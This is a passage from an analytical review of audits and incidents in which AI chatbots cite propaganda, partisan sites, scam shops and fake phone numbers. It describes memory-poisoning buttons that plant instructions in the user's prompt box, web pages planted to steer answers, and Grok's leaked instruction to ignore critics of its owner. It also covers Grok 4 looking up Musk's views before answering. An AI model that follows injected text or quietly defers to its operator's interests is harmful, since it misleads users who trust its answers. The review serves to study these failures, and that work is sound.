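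NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed on Pravda claims 24% of the time, counting both false answers and non-answers. The failure rate in its March audit, counted the same way, was 52%. Unless the new questions were easier, the problem had halved within months.

### Where reliable coverage is missing

Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that "data voids" could explain the Pravda citations they did find. A data void is a topic that good sources barely cover, so a search on it returns whatever else exists. Chatbots would then cite Pravda because they found nothing better, even if the network had not corrupted them.

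The researchers tested the idea with three kinds of question. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three were about well-known claims that the mainstream press had often debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Assistants should cite Pravda for all three kinds if grooming has worked, but mainly for the obscure ones if data voids are the cause. The table uses the counts in the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025).

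| Questions | Answers citing Pravda, all four chatbots | Copilot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 0 of 96 (0%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Taken from NewsGuard | 14 of 160 (9%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 20 of 160 (13%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All | 34 of 416 (8%) | 28 of 104 (27%) |

An auditor could therefore have reported anything from 0% to 50% by choosing the questions and the chatbot. The overall 8% also depends on the researchers' decision to ask five obscure questions and three familiar ones. It rests on less evidence than 416 answers would normally provide, because repeating a question shows how consistent a chatbot's answers are but not how it would answer a different question. All 34 citations came from five of the 52 chatbot-question pairs, and in three of those pairs Copilot cited Pravda all eight times.

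The data-void explanation fits the citations well but the false answers less well. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site, so a shortage of better pages than Pravda's can't have directly caused its false answers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that the models invented the false answers, but they think it unlikely because different chatbots gave false answers to the same questions. That evidence is weaker if the models learned from much of the same text, as Yang and Menczer suspect.

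Other evidence suggests that missing coverage is only part of the explanation. An article in Ridl, a journal on Russian affairs, reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reached the same conclusion about information gaps. Yet the chatbots it tested cited pro-Kremlin sources far more often on NATO and the prospects for peace talks than on Ukrainian refugees. Reporters cover peace talks heavily, so those citations need another explanation. The chatbots may have cited pro-Kremlin media because the Kremlin is a party to the talks and its media are an obvious place to look for its position.

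The two explanations are also partly compatible. When someone invents an event, no reliable outlet will have covered it, and that gap in coverage lasts until a fact-checker notices. The concept that Liu and colleagues invented spread through such a gap. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps even if, as Alyukov and colleagues argue of the Pravda network, it copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and does not seem to aim at them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise attributes some of these failures to accident and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

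The remedy depends partly on the cause. Blocking the network's sites would help, but NewsGuard notes that new ones keep appearing and that the same stories remain available from the original outlets. If the cause is a lack of reliable articles on a subject, publishing one could fix the problem for every assistant at once. This is hardest in languages with few speakers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, a 2026 study of a service in Iceland, found that trustworthy Icelandic material was scarce or absent for many questions about a contested referendum. Anyone trying to influence such a vote would have few genuine articles to compete with.

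### Chatbots compared with search results

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from the American public broadcaster NPR, compares chatbots with search engines, which neither Pravda study did. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude). NPR ran them through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and also collected the AI summaries that the first three display above their links.

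NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. All six pointed out the mistake when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots NewsGuard tested in March 2025 debunked only 48% of the claims, but NPR's test had no malign prompts, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is progress.

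In comparing chatbots with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often, which is a strong result because the test is easy for search engines to pass. A page with nine false links and one good one would pass, although many people would click on a false one. State-controlled and state-aligned media appeared at largely similar rates in the AI answers and the search links, so the chatbots' advantage probably came more from how they used their sources than from finding better ones.

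The AI summaries failed more often than the ordinary links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. NPR's test does not explain why summaries do worse than chatbots. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when a user tells them to look at the evidence again. Quick summaries may do worse because they are produced without that second look.

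Google objected to the method even though its products did fairly well. Its spokesperson argued that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The first objection is partly fair, since NPR's strict standard for a debunk excluded partly helpful answers. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The sixth paragraph of the answer added that Meta AI could find no official confirmation. That warning would help a careful reader, but anyone who read the answer in a hurry would think a respected magazine had reported the story.

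The comparison is also limited, in a way Google did not raise, because all 15 stories were falsehoods NewsGuard had already checked. Each had therefore been debunked, though a search engine might not find the debunking. New falsehoods that nobody has checked could be harder to identify. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

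### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how chatbots use political sites that pose as local news. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, using election questions that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. At least one partisan site was cited in 81 answers (48.2%). Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

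| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 (70.8%) |
| Copilot | 13 (54.2%) |
| Perplexity | 13 (54.2%) |
| Claude | 12 (50.0%) |
| Gemini | 10 (41.7%) |
| Meta AI | 9 (37.5%) |
| Grok | 7 (29.2%) |

Each chatbot's score is based on 24 answers, so one answer changes it by about four percentage points. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the chatbots in the middle could easily change order in another test.

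Citing a partisan site differs from repeating Russian propaganda because the article may be accurate. The audit did not measure whether the answers were false or whether they changed anybody's vote. But readers lose information they need to weigh the article. People who see a candidate's leaflet know who paid for it, while people who read an answer citing *The Alaska Independent* may take it for a newspaper or confuse it with the *Juneau Independent*, an unrelated local outlet that does report news. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

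Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's explanation is that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, which is simpler than attributing the gap to a lean in the models like the one Yang and Menczer found in their ratings. If that is correct, a right-leaning network could close the gap by publishing more articles, which is cheap to do with a language model.

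A month later, Huo (2026) reported for NPR on another group of such sites in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. ChatGPT cited them, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ten sites each promoted one Democrat in a close House race, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. Gemini may be less cautious with other networks, since it cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers in NewsGuard's audit.

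NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first because he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. All 16 stories on that site are about McCann. ChatGPT's statement may be true, because a site that writes about one candidate's plans can make them the most detailed online. An assistant that ranks candidates by how much it can find about them will favour whoever has such a site. A fact-check of the answer could miss this problem, because neither the site nor the answer has to contain a false claim.

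Audits that apply broader standards report higher failure rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The study found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Much of the gap between these figures therefore comes from judgments about bias and sourcing, on which graders are more likely to disagree than on factual errors such as a wrong date.

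### Risky shops

Shops are easier to grade than news because a site impersonating Birkenstock is fake regardless of the shopper's politics. Podqi ran the largest of these audits in two rounds in September 2026 and published it in November. It asked assistants where to buy each brand, whether the brand ships abroad and what its regional websites are. About 9% of the 6,795 answers showed at least one risky site. Antipov reports rates of 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

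Since 57% of those risky answers recommended the site, about one in 20 of all answers in the study recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT warned the shopper in 24% of its risky answers, compared with 9% for the three chatbots together. If each chatbot answered a third of the questions, ChatGPT gave most of the warnings, and Perplexity and Gemini warned in only a few percent of their risky answers. Gemini still looks safest overall because it showed so few risky sites.

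Questions about international delivery and regional shops produced risky sites 16% of the time. The chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. A shopper in Norway who asks for a brand's Norwegian site assumes that one exists, and the chatbot may accept that assumption, as chatbots did with the question about Zelensky. Perplexity once called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Questions about well-known brands produced risky links about half as often as questions about smaller ones. This fits Luo and Chen's laboratory finding that models resist fakes better where they already recognize the leading names.

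Podqi's broad definition of "risky" covers shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. No one can lose money at an abandoned address now, but a fraudster could buy it and inherit the chatbot's recommendation. Buying a convincing copy of a handbag is also a different harm from paying for shoes that never arrive. Neither Antipov nor Landymore gives the share of each kind of risky site, so readers can't treat the 9% as the chance of encountering a shop that steals customers' money.

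In a narrower test, the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a lower figure, with malicious links in 1.7% of the AI responses, or about 49 of 2,905. The responses contained 20,706 links altogether, so the share of links that were malicious may have been far below 1%. Testing big brands and defining "malicious" strictly would both lower the rate. The ​finding could still be the more serious one, because a customer who types a bank password into a fake login page can lose far more than the price of a pair of shoes.

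The rate of risky answers in Podqi's study fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. Antipov doesn't explain the drop. The companies may have updated their products, search engines may have removed some of the sites, or the mix of questions may have differed. The November headlines describe the chatbots as they were in September. The published figures also cover only the three chatbots and give no matching rate for ordinary search results, so readers can't tell whether the same shoppers would have been safer using a search engine.

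### What the auditors sell

Podqi sells brands protection against counterfeits, so finding more risky links helps it promote its service. Netcraft is in a similar position. Both companies therefore have a reason to prefer broad definitions and questions that chatbots handle badly, though this doesn't make their counts wrong. Readers can allow for this incentive more easily when an auditor publishes every question and answer.

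NewsGuard's interests are more complicated, because it sells a remedy for the danger it measures. It sells ratings of news sites and a catalogue of false claims, and it used that catalogue to write the questions for its Pravda audit. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would display its ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In the same announcement, it said that leading chatbots repeat false claims 28.79% of the time on controversial news topics, and that users have no way to recognize a bad source "unless NewsGuard tells them".

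Some evidence suggests that this has not simply biased the results. In NPR's test, NewsGuard supplied the stories and questioned the chatbots, but NPR did the analysis itself, and the chatbots did well. NPR also reports that Wack's academic audits, which tested some of the same chatbots on similar claims, found a similar range of failure rates. The Pravda audit is easier to criticize, mainly because its headline figure combined results from ordinary questions with results from attempts to make the chatbots produce misinformation.

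Heavy reliance on one company, NewsGuard, is a more lasting concern. Loru and colleagues tested models against its ratings, and Yang and Menczer used expert scores based partly on them. NPR used its fact-checks to judge which answers were right, and its staff chose the sites for the election audit. If NewsGuard misjudges a newspaper, several apparently separate pieces of evidence will contain the same mistake. Models whose ratings differ from NewsGuard's will score badly, the audits will count citations of that newspaper as failures, and subscribers will see a warning beside it in their chatbot.

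Some readers also have little reason to accept NewsGuard's assessment of a chatbot's judgment. Neves and colleagues found that American Republicans and Germans who reject the mainstream media rank outlets very differently from expert raters. Users of the extension at least choose to pay for the ratings and can see them next to the answer. If an AI company built the same ratings into its assistant, users who distrust NewsGuard might not know that it had influenced what they read.

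### Questions that people may never ask

An audit reports how often an assistant fails on the auditor's questions. How often it fails its users depends also on what they ask. If w(q) is the share of users' questions that are of type q, and f(q) is the assistant's failure rate on that type, the overall rate is

w(1)f(1) + w(2)f(2) + w(3)f(3) + …,

with one term for each type of question. Auditors measure f for a few types that they expect to cause trouble. They seldom know w.

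In Alyukov and colleagues' study, Copilot cited the Pravda network in 50% of its answers about details found only in Pravda stories and in none of its answers about well-known claims. If one in a thousand of the questions people ask Copilot about the war concerned such a detail, and the rest were about well-known claims, it would cite the network in only 0.05% of its answers, but that would still be 500 answers for every million questions.

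Averages also don't show who is asking. Few people in the United States want to know about the candidates in Michigan's 4th district, but those who do are likely to vote there. Questions about falsehoods are concentrated in a similar way, because people tend to ask about a strange story just after seeing it. Novaknown cites a February 2026 survey in which the Pew Research Center found that 13% of US adults get news from chatbots, which indicates the size of the audience but not what people ask.

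Companies can also fix their answers to the audited questions without fixing anything else. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google told NPR that it had updated some of its responses. Anyone who reran the same 30 questions would now see an improvement, even if the products were no better at handling new falsehoods. NewsGuard keeps its prompts private, which guards against this problem but also stops outsiders from checking its work. An auditor could get most of both benefits by writing new questions for each round and publishing the old ones.

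Google called NPR's questions "rare," a claim it can check against its own search records but outsiders can't. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Auditors could then weight each failure by how often people ask that kind of question, and focus on subjects that many people ask about but that have little reliable coverage.

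## Reported incidents: outside manipulation and changes by the operator

An incident can prove that a public product failed under real conditions, which a laboratory attack can't, but it can't show how often the product fails. Auditors know how many questions they asked, while someone who reports an incident usually has no such total. The report starts with one strange answer or one traced scam, and nobody counted the good answers or the bad ones that went unnoticed.

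The number of published incidents depends on three things:

bad answers × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it.

If reports double in a year, assistants may be failing more often, or more journalists may be looking for failures. Ridiculous answers are also far easier to notice than a slight preference for one brand of accounting software, so published cases are a poor guide to which failures are common.

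### A button that changes what the assistant remembers

Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already typed in. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were adding a second request to these buttons, for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The practice, which Microsoft calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning", is a form of memory poisoning used for marketing.

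In the SearchGEO experiment, instructions hidden in web pages had almost no effect on recent models. The buttons get around this resistance by putting their text in the box where the user types. A model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages may still follow that text, because the software presents it as the user's own words.

When an assistant saves the instruction to memory, one click can affect its answers in later conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people click such a button and the assistant stores the note for 300 of them. If each of the 300 asks two relevant questions a month, and the note changes one answer in ten, the company gains 60 altered recommendations a month, or 720 in a year if nobody deletes the notes. The total depends as much on how long the notes stay in memory as on the number of clicks.

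The Microsoft team reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. These were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Some prompts planted whole paragraphs of advertising copy in the assistant's memory, and one promoted a site with an address that was easy to confuse with a well-known one. Free tools, including website plugins, let a company add such a button without writing code.

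These figures count attempts, and a distinct prompt might have reached ten people or a million. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note, or whether any recommendation changed. Its example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft also found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

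The true number of attempts could still be much higher. The researchers looked only at email, while most people would see these buttons on websites. The detection method that Microsoft recommends to customers searches for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", so it could miss links from marketers who chose other words. Microsoft sells both an assistant and the security software that looks for these links, so it has reasons to understate the danger to its own product and exaggerate the danger in general.

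Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, compares the practice to search-engine optimization and expects it to become big business. The comparison seems right and suggests that the gains may not last. If five software companies each get the same assistant to remember them as the best, the notes partly cancel out, similar to what Nestaas and colleagues found when every seller attacked at once. The user still ends up with five false preferences and a less useful assistant.

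Many of the sites in Microsoft's sample have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a whole site may also give extra weight to a stranger's comment there. Microsoft did not test this, but experiments by Zhang and colleagues make it plausible, since a dozen planted words could put an invented business into a report.

Users can usually find and delete the stored notes in their assistant's settings, but they have to suspect a problem first. Microsoft also advises asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. This may expose a crude instruction, but a reasonable-sounding explanation is weak evidence that the recommendation is sound.

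### An invented hot-dog champion

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, changed what several assistants told people by publishing one article on his personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat and put him first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Claude did not repeat it, though it may only have been slower to find the page.

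The subject was an easy target because almost nobody had searched for it and no other page contradicted Germain, making it a data void of the kind Alyukov and colleagues describe. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the hot dog eating title from him with an article about a later contest, and failed. He suspects that his own BBC report on the hoax, along with other people's posts about it, had given his name more weight in search results, which would mean that publicity calling the claim false helped the claim persist.

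The commercial cases that Germain found are more worrying because people do ask about these kinds of products and services. Gizmodo describes a brand of cannabis gummies that got AI tools to say, falsely, that its products were "free from side effects". Answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts drew on press releases from the businesses they recommended. A reader would probably allow for bias in a clinic's press release, but can't see that bias when an assistant turns the release into a plain recommendation.

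Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo repeated the hot-dog question, Google's AI answered that no prominent technology journalists were known to eat competitively. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of famous reporters. When pressed for real information, it dismissed the story as coming from a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to that source.

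Germain had planted a second story, about traffic police who were champion hula-hoopers. When the Scientific American host searched for it during their interview, Google's AI Overview named two of the invented officers and described their routines. Correcting the hot-dog answer had evidently not fixed the underlying weakness.

In May 2026 Google reworded its spam policies for websites to expressly cover attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Pages that break the rules can lose their place in search results. PPC Land notes that the policies had not previously named AI Overviews or AI Mode. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

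The rule should deter established companies, because losing their place in Google's results could cost them far more than a planted recommendation earns. It will do less to deter fraudsters who can easily set up a new site under another name.

Germain's hoax also does not show how often an ordinary person would succeed. Liu and colleagues partly address this question in a follow-up to their live experiment. They invented ten harmless topics, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. They asked ten AI search services three questions about each topic every day for a week, which produced 2,100 answers.

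For one abstract concept, six of the ten services used the planted posts, which appeared in about 35% of the 210 answers. The posts on another topic failed completely, apparently because the services misread its name. Perplexity and two Chinese assistants, Doubao and Yuanbao, cited the posts most widely, while DeepSeek cited none on any topic. It is therefore believable that a hoax fooled three products in a day, but that result is not typical of every topic or service. The invented topics were also easier targets than a well-known bank would be.

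### False phone numbers in AI answers

Criminals have planted false claims about well-known banks and other companies. In September 2026, Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz published an investigation of Dark Sourcery, a campaign that fills the web with false contact details for real companies so that AI assistants will repeat them. The researchers found attacks aimed at customers of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Bank of America, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026).

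The fraud relies on urgency. For example, a traveller with a cancelled flight asks for the airline's phone number, and the assistant gives one that belongs to the criminals. The person who answers sounds professional and may offer to rebook the flight for more than the airline would charge, or may steal a password or money. The criminals also planted email addresses, login pages and software updates.

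Criminals posted the false details in documents, reviews, video descriptions and support pages, on sites such as Medium and YouTube and on university and government sites. The researchers found tens of thousands of malicious pages. An assistant that judges a page by its host is likely to believe false details on a reputable site. One gang can also post the same number in many places, so that several sources seem to agree.

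The researchers counted a case as an attack only if ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews gave a false detail in an answer, supported by a source that seemed to exist to spread it. This is stronger evidence than Microsoft's because the assistant had to have repeated the false claim. It doesn't show how many callers reached a fraudster, and the researchers stressed that the same question did not produce the false answer every time.

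That instability makes the 374 hard to interpret. If an assistant gives a false number in 1% of its answers about a company, a researcher who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. A long list of affected brands could therefore come from frequent errors or from many searches.

Variation in an assistant's answers makes the problem easy to dismiss. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. If, for example, the false number appears in 2% of answers, somebody who checks the report by asking ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, yet about 20,000 of every million people who ask will get the fraudster's number. Repeating a query a few times is therefore a bad test for an assistant, although it suits ordinary software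 bugs, which either happen again or don't.

Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. The Globes headline describes the companies as denying liability, which overstates their position, because a decision about a reward scheme does not determine legal responsibility. But several of the impersonated companies also declined to act, saying that nobody had broken into their systems. A customer who lost money could therefore find that the airline, the assistant's developer and the operator of the site that hosted the page each considered the problem someone else's responsibility.

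Aurascape, a security company, had already found scam phone numbers planted in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, as Gizmodo reported. *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers*, an August 2025 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, mentions victims who lost money after calling such numbers. This is thin evidence of the scale of the harm, because an AI system wrote the entry's summary and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view.

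Contact details ought to be easier to protect than product recommendations, because an airline is the authority on its own phone number, while no single authority can say which shoe is best. An assistant could give only phone numbers it finds on the company's official site. But it would first have to identify that site, and Podqi's audit found that assistants sometimes invent regional shops or name the wrong one.

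This defence failed with the clone shops. Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next absorbed it, so the brand no longer had an official website for an assistant to prefer, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). That may have made the Russell & Bromley fraud easier, but ChatGPT also linked to a clone of Dunelm, a home-furnishings chain that does have a working site.

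### Political campaigns aimed at chatbots

Governments and political groups try to influence assistants by the same route. The Hanover Institute, an Israel-backed body, published 124 reports on subjects such as Gaza and antisemitism in nine days, far more than a research institute could produce by ordinary means. It used technology designed to get its material cited by ChatGPT and similar tools (Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*). In the United States, researchers found a network of fake local news sites covering 14 states that they believe was built to influence chatbots' answers about political races (Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*).

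The number of reports or websites a campaign produces measures the effort behind it, but a large output isn't good evidence that the campaign changed public opinion. Critics of the Hanover Institute's strategy say it may shape chatbot answers, but Israel's standing with Americans has continued to fall. The reports may still have had some influence, since opinion might have fallen faster without them.

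### What happened to Grok's instructions

An operator can change which sources an assistant trusts by changing its instructions, without planting anything on the web. The clearest documented example is Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which many people on the social network X use to check claims. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal the instructions that xAI gave it with every conversation. They included a line directing it to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

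That line was a trust judgment that excluded a whole class of sources because of their conclusion, regardless of the quality of their evidence. A user who asked who spread the most misinformation would have received an answer that looked like the result of a search, with no sign that the operator had already excluded some results.

Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users objected. Outsiders can't check who approved the change. If Babuschkin's account is accurate, it clears the company's leaders of censorship but shows that one person could alter a public assistant's judgments without review.

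A similar failure followed in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. It promised to publish the instructions, stop staff from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

In July 2025, after xAI had published Grok's instructions, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found nothing in the instructions that called for it. xAI attributed the searches to the model's reasoning that an AI has no opinions of its own and that, because xAI had made it, it should look up what the company or Musk had said. The company then added an instruction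 for Grok to base its answers on its own analysis.

The February line was an explicit order that anyone could read once it was discovered. The July preference came from how the model interpreted its own position, and people noticed it only because the product displayed its searches. An assistant that hid those steps could have given the same answers without anyone learning why. To detect the preference, users would need to compare the assistant's opinions with its owner's on many questions, and even then they might mistake a shared view for deference.

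These reports don't measure how many of Grok's answers changed. A few people published their conversations, and the most striking ones spread. But the February instruction is better evidence of reach than most incident reports, because xAI attached it to ordinary conversations, so its effect didn't depend on users finding a particular page.

### Advertising and shopping commissions

Schneier's worry about a hotel paying for an assistant's recommendation has become more immediate as assistants have added advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States, for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the answers, not to let them influence the answers, and not to sell users' conversations to advertisers. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.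 Google already placed ads in its AI search results. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising.

A label lets a shopper discount a sponsored shoe shop that appears in a marked box below the answer. It doesn't help if payment affects which shops the answer itself recommends, so the promise to keep ads from influencing the answer matters more than the label.

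Commissions make separation harder because the company earns money only when somebody buys. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid a fee on each completed sale. OpenAI described its product results as unsponsored and said that it gave no preference to products available through its checkout. But it also said that checkout availability, along with price and quality, could affect the order of merchants selling the same product. Considering checkout availability is reasonable because a quicker purchase may suit the user, but it also favours merchants who pay the fee.

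Even a small bias could be profitable for an assistant's operator. Suppose an assistant influences ten million purchases a year, averaging £50 each, and the operator takes a 5% commission from participating shops. Steering an extra 2% of those purchases to these shops would earn the operator £500,000 a year (200,000 × £2.50). Shoppers would not notice, because most recommendations would stay the same and the paying shops might be perfectly good.

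An outside auditor could look for such a bias by asking the same shopping questions through accounts with and without advertising, then comparing how often each recommends the advertiser. If payment raises the rate from 10% to 12%, the auditor needs about 3,800 independent answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. The answers would need to come from many different questions, because results from a handful repeated thousands of times might hold only for those questions.

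Even a careful comparison of accounts could miss a bias that affects everybody, because the operator might adjust one ranking system for all users, including those who never see an advertisement. A better test would follow the same shops before and after they began to pay, alongside similar shops that never did. Outsiders would need to know when each payment started and allow for other changes, since a shop that buys advertising may also improve its website. The operator could run a cleaner experiment by randomly assigning shops to pay or not, but users would have to trust it to publish an unwelcome result.

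In Allouah and colleagues' simulated shop, the models were slightly less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored". This offers limited reassurance, because the shop's imaginary owner had no control over the models. An operator that sells both the advertisement and the advice can change the assistant's instructions, product ranking or training. It could also bias the assistant unintentionally, for example by training it to produce answers that lead to more purchases.

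### Which route is easier to repair

An outsider needs very few resources to start. Germain needed one article, and the companies in Microsoft's report could use a free plugin. But outsiders reach only the people whose assistants retrieve the planted page or who click the poisoned button. The operator can change every conversation at once, at almost no expense as long as nobody finds out.

How long a fault lasts can matter as much as the share of answers it affects. Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 questions a day on some subject. An operator's instruction that distorts all of those answers for two days affects 200,000 answers. A false phone number that appears in 2% of answers for 100 days affects the same number. The instruction would probably cause a public scandal, while the false number could look like a series of unrelated misfortunes to the people who called it.

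Outside manipulation also leaves more evidence than changes by the operator. Anyone can inspect a planted page, and a careful user can read the text behind a "Summarize with AI" button. The public has no comparable way to examine an operator's private instructions, ranking rules and training. People discovered Grok's February instruction by luck, because the assistant repeated it when asked, rather than through a system of oversight.

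A central advisor makes fraud easier to block once its operator decides to act. Taking down Dark Sourcery's pages one at a time is close to hopeless, because thousands of new ones appear every day and saved copies of deleted pages keep supplying false details to AI tools, according to Globes. An assistant's developer could instead block a fraudulent phone number in every answer, however many pages repeat it. If people relied on ten unconnected advisors, somebody would have to persuade ten companies to block the number.

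Poisoned memories are harder to clean up because the false notes sit in separate accounts. Blocking the button prevents new notes but leaves the old ones in place. The operator could search all its users' memories for suspicious entries, but this would mean inspecting private information and might delete a genuine preference. It could also ask users to confirm any new note that names a company as trustworthy, which would interrupt them occasionally without anyone reading their memories.

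Central repair depends on the operator accepting that something is wrong. xAI removed the February instruction quickly because users had found the exact line and made it public. Dark Sourcery had documented cases of fraud, but OpenAI still would not keep the researchers' report open. Operators could make such reports easier to act on by logging the pages used for each answer, so that investigators could examine the original failure without reproducing it. If the operator chose the bias itself, a log that only the operator can read won't help. Users then need a regulator or an outside auditor with access to the instructions and ranking rules.

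## Experiments and usage records: what people do with AI verdicts

A fraudulent phone number in an assistant's answer does harm only if somebody calls it. Researchers have two ways to find out what people do with AI verdicts. They can run experiments that show people verdicts, some of them wrong, and ask what they believe. They can also study records of what people have asked a public assistant, which cover far more people but rarely show whether anyone believed the answers.

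"Dependence on AI" can mean use, overreliance or loss of skill, and confusing them makes it easy to read too much into this evidence. Use is asking an assistant about a claim. Overreliance is accepting its wrong verdicts when ignoring it, or looking at the evidence, would have given a better answer. People have lost skill if they now judge worse without the assistant than they did before they started using it. Millions of questions to an assistant don't establish overreliance, since the people asking could be checking every answer. Someone can also rely too much on a tool for years without losing skill, if they were never good at the task.

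### How verdicts change what people believe

An early experiment found that AI fact-checks did not help people on average and sometimes misled them. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive no fact-checks, human-written fact-checks, ChatGPT 3.5 fact-checks, or a button that revealed the ChatGPT fact-checks.

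The researchers registered their plan in advance and measured discernment, the gap between a person's belief in true items and in false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 35% of the false ones has a discernment of 25 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. Compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could have been chance, and optional ones hardly changed it.

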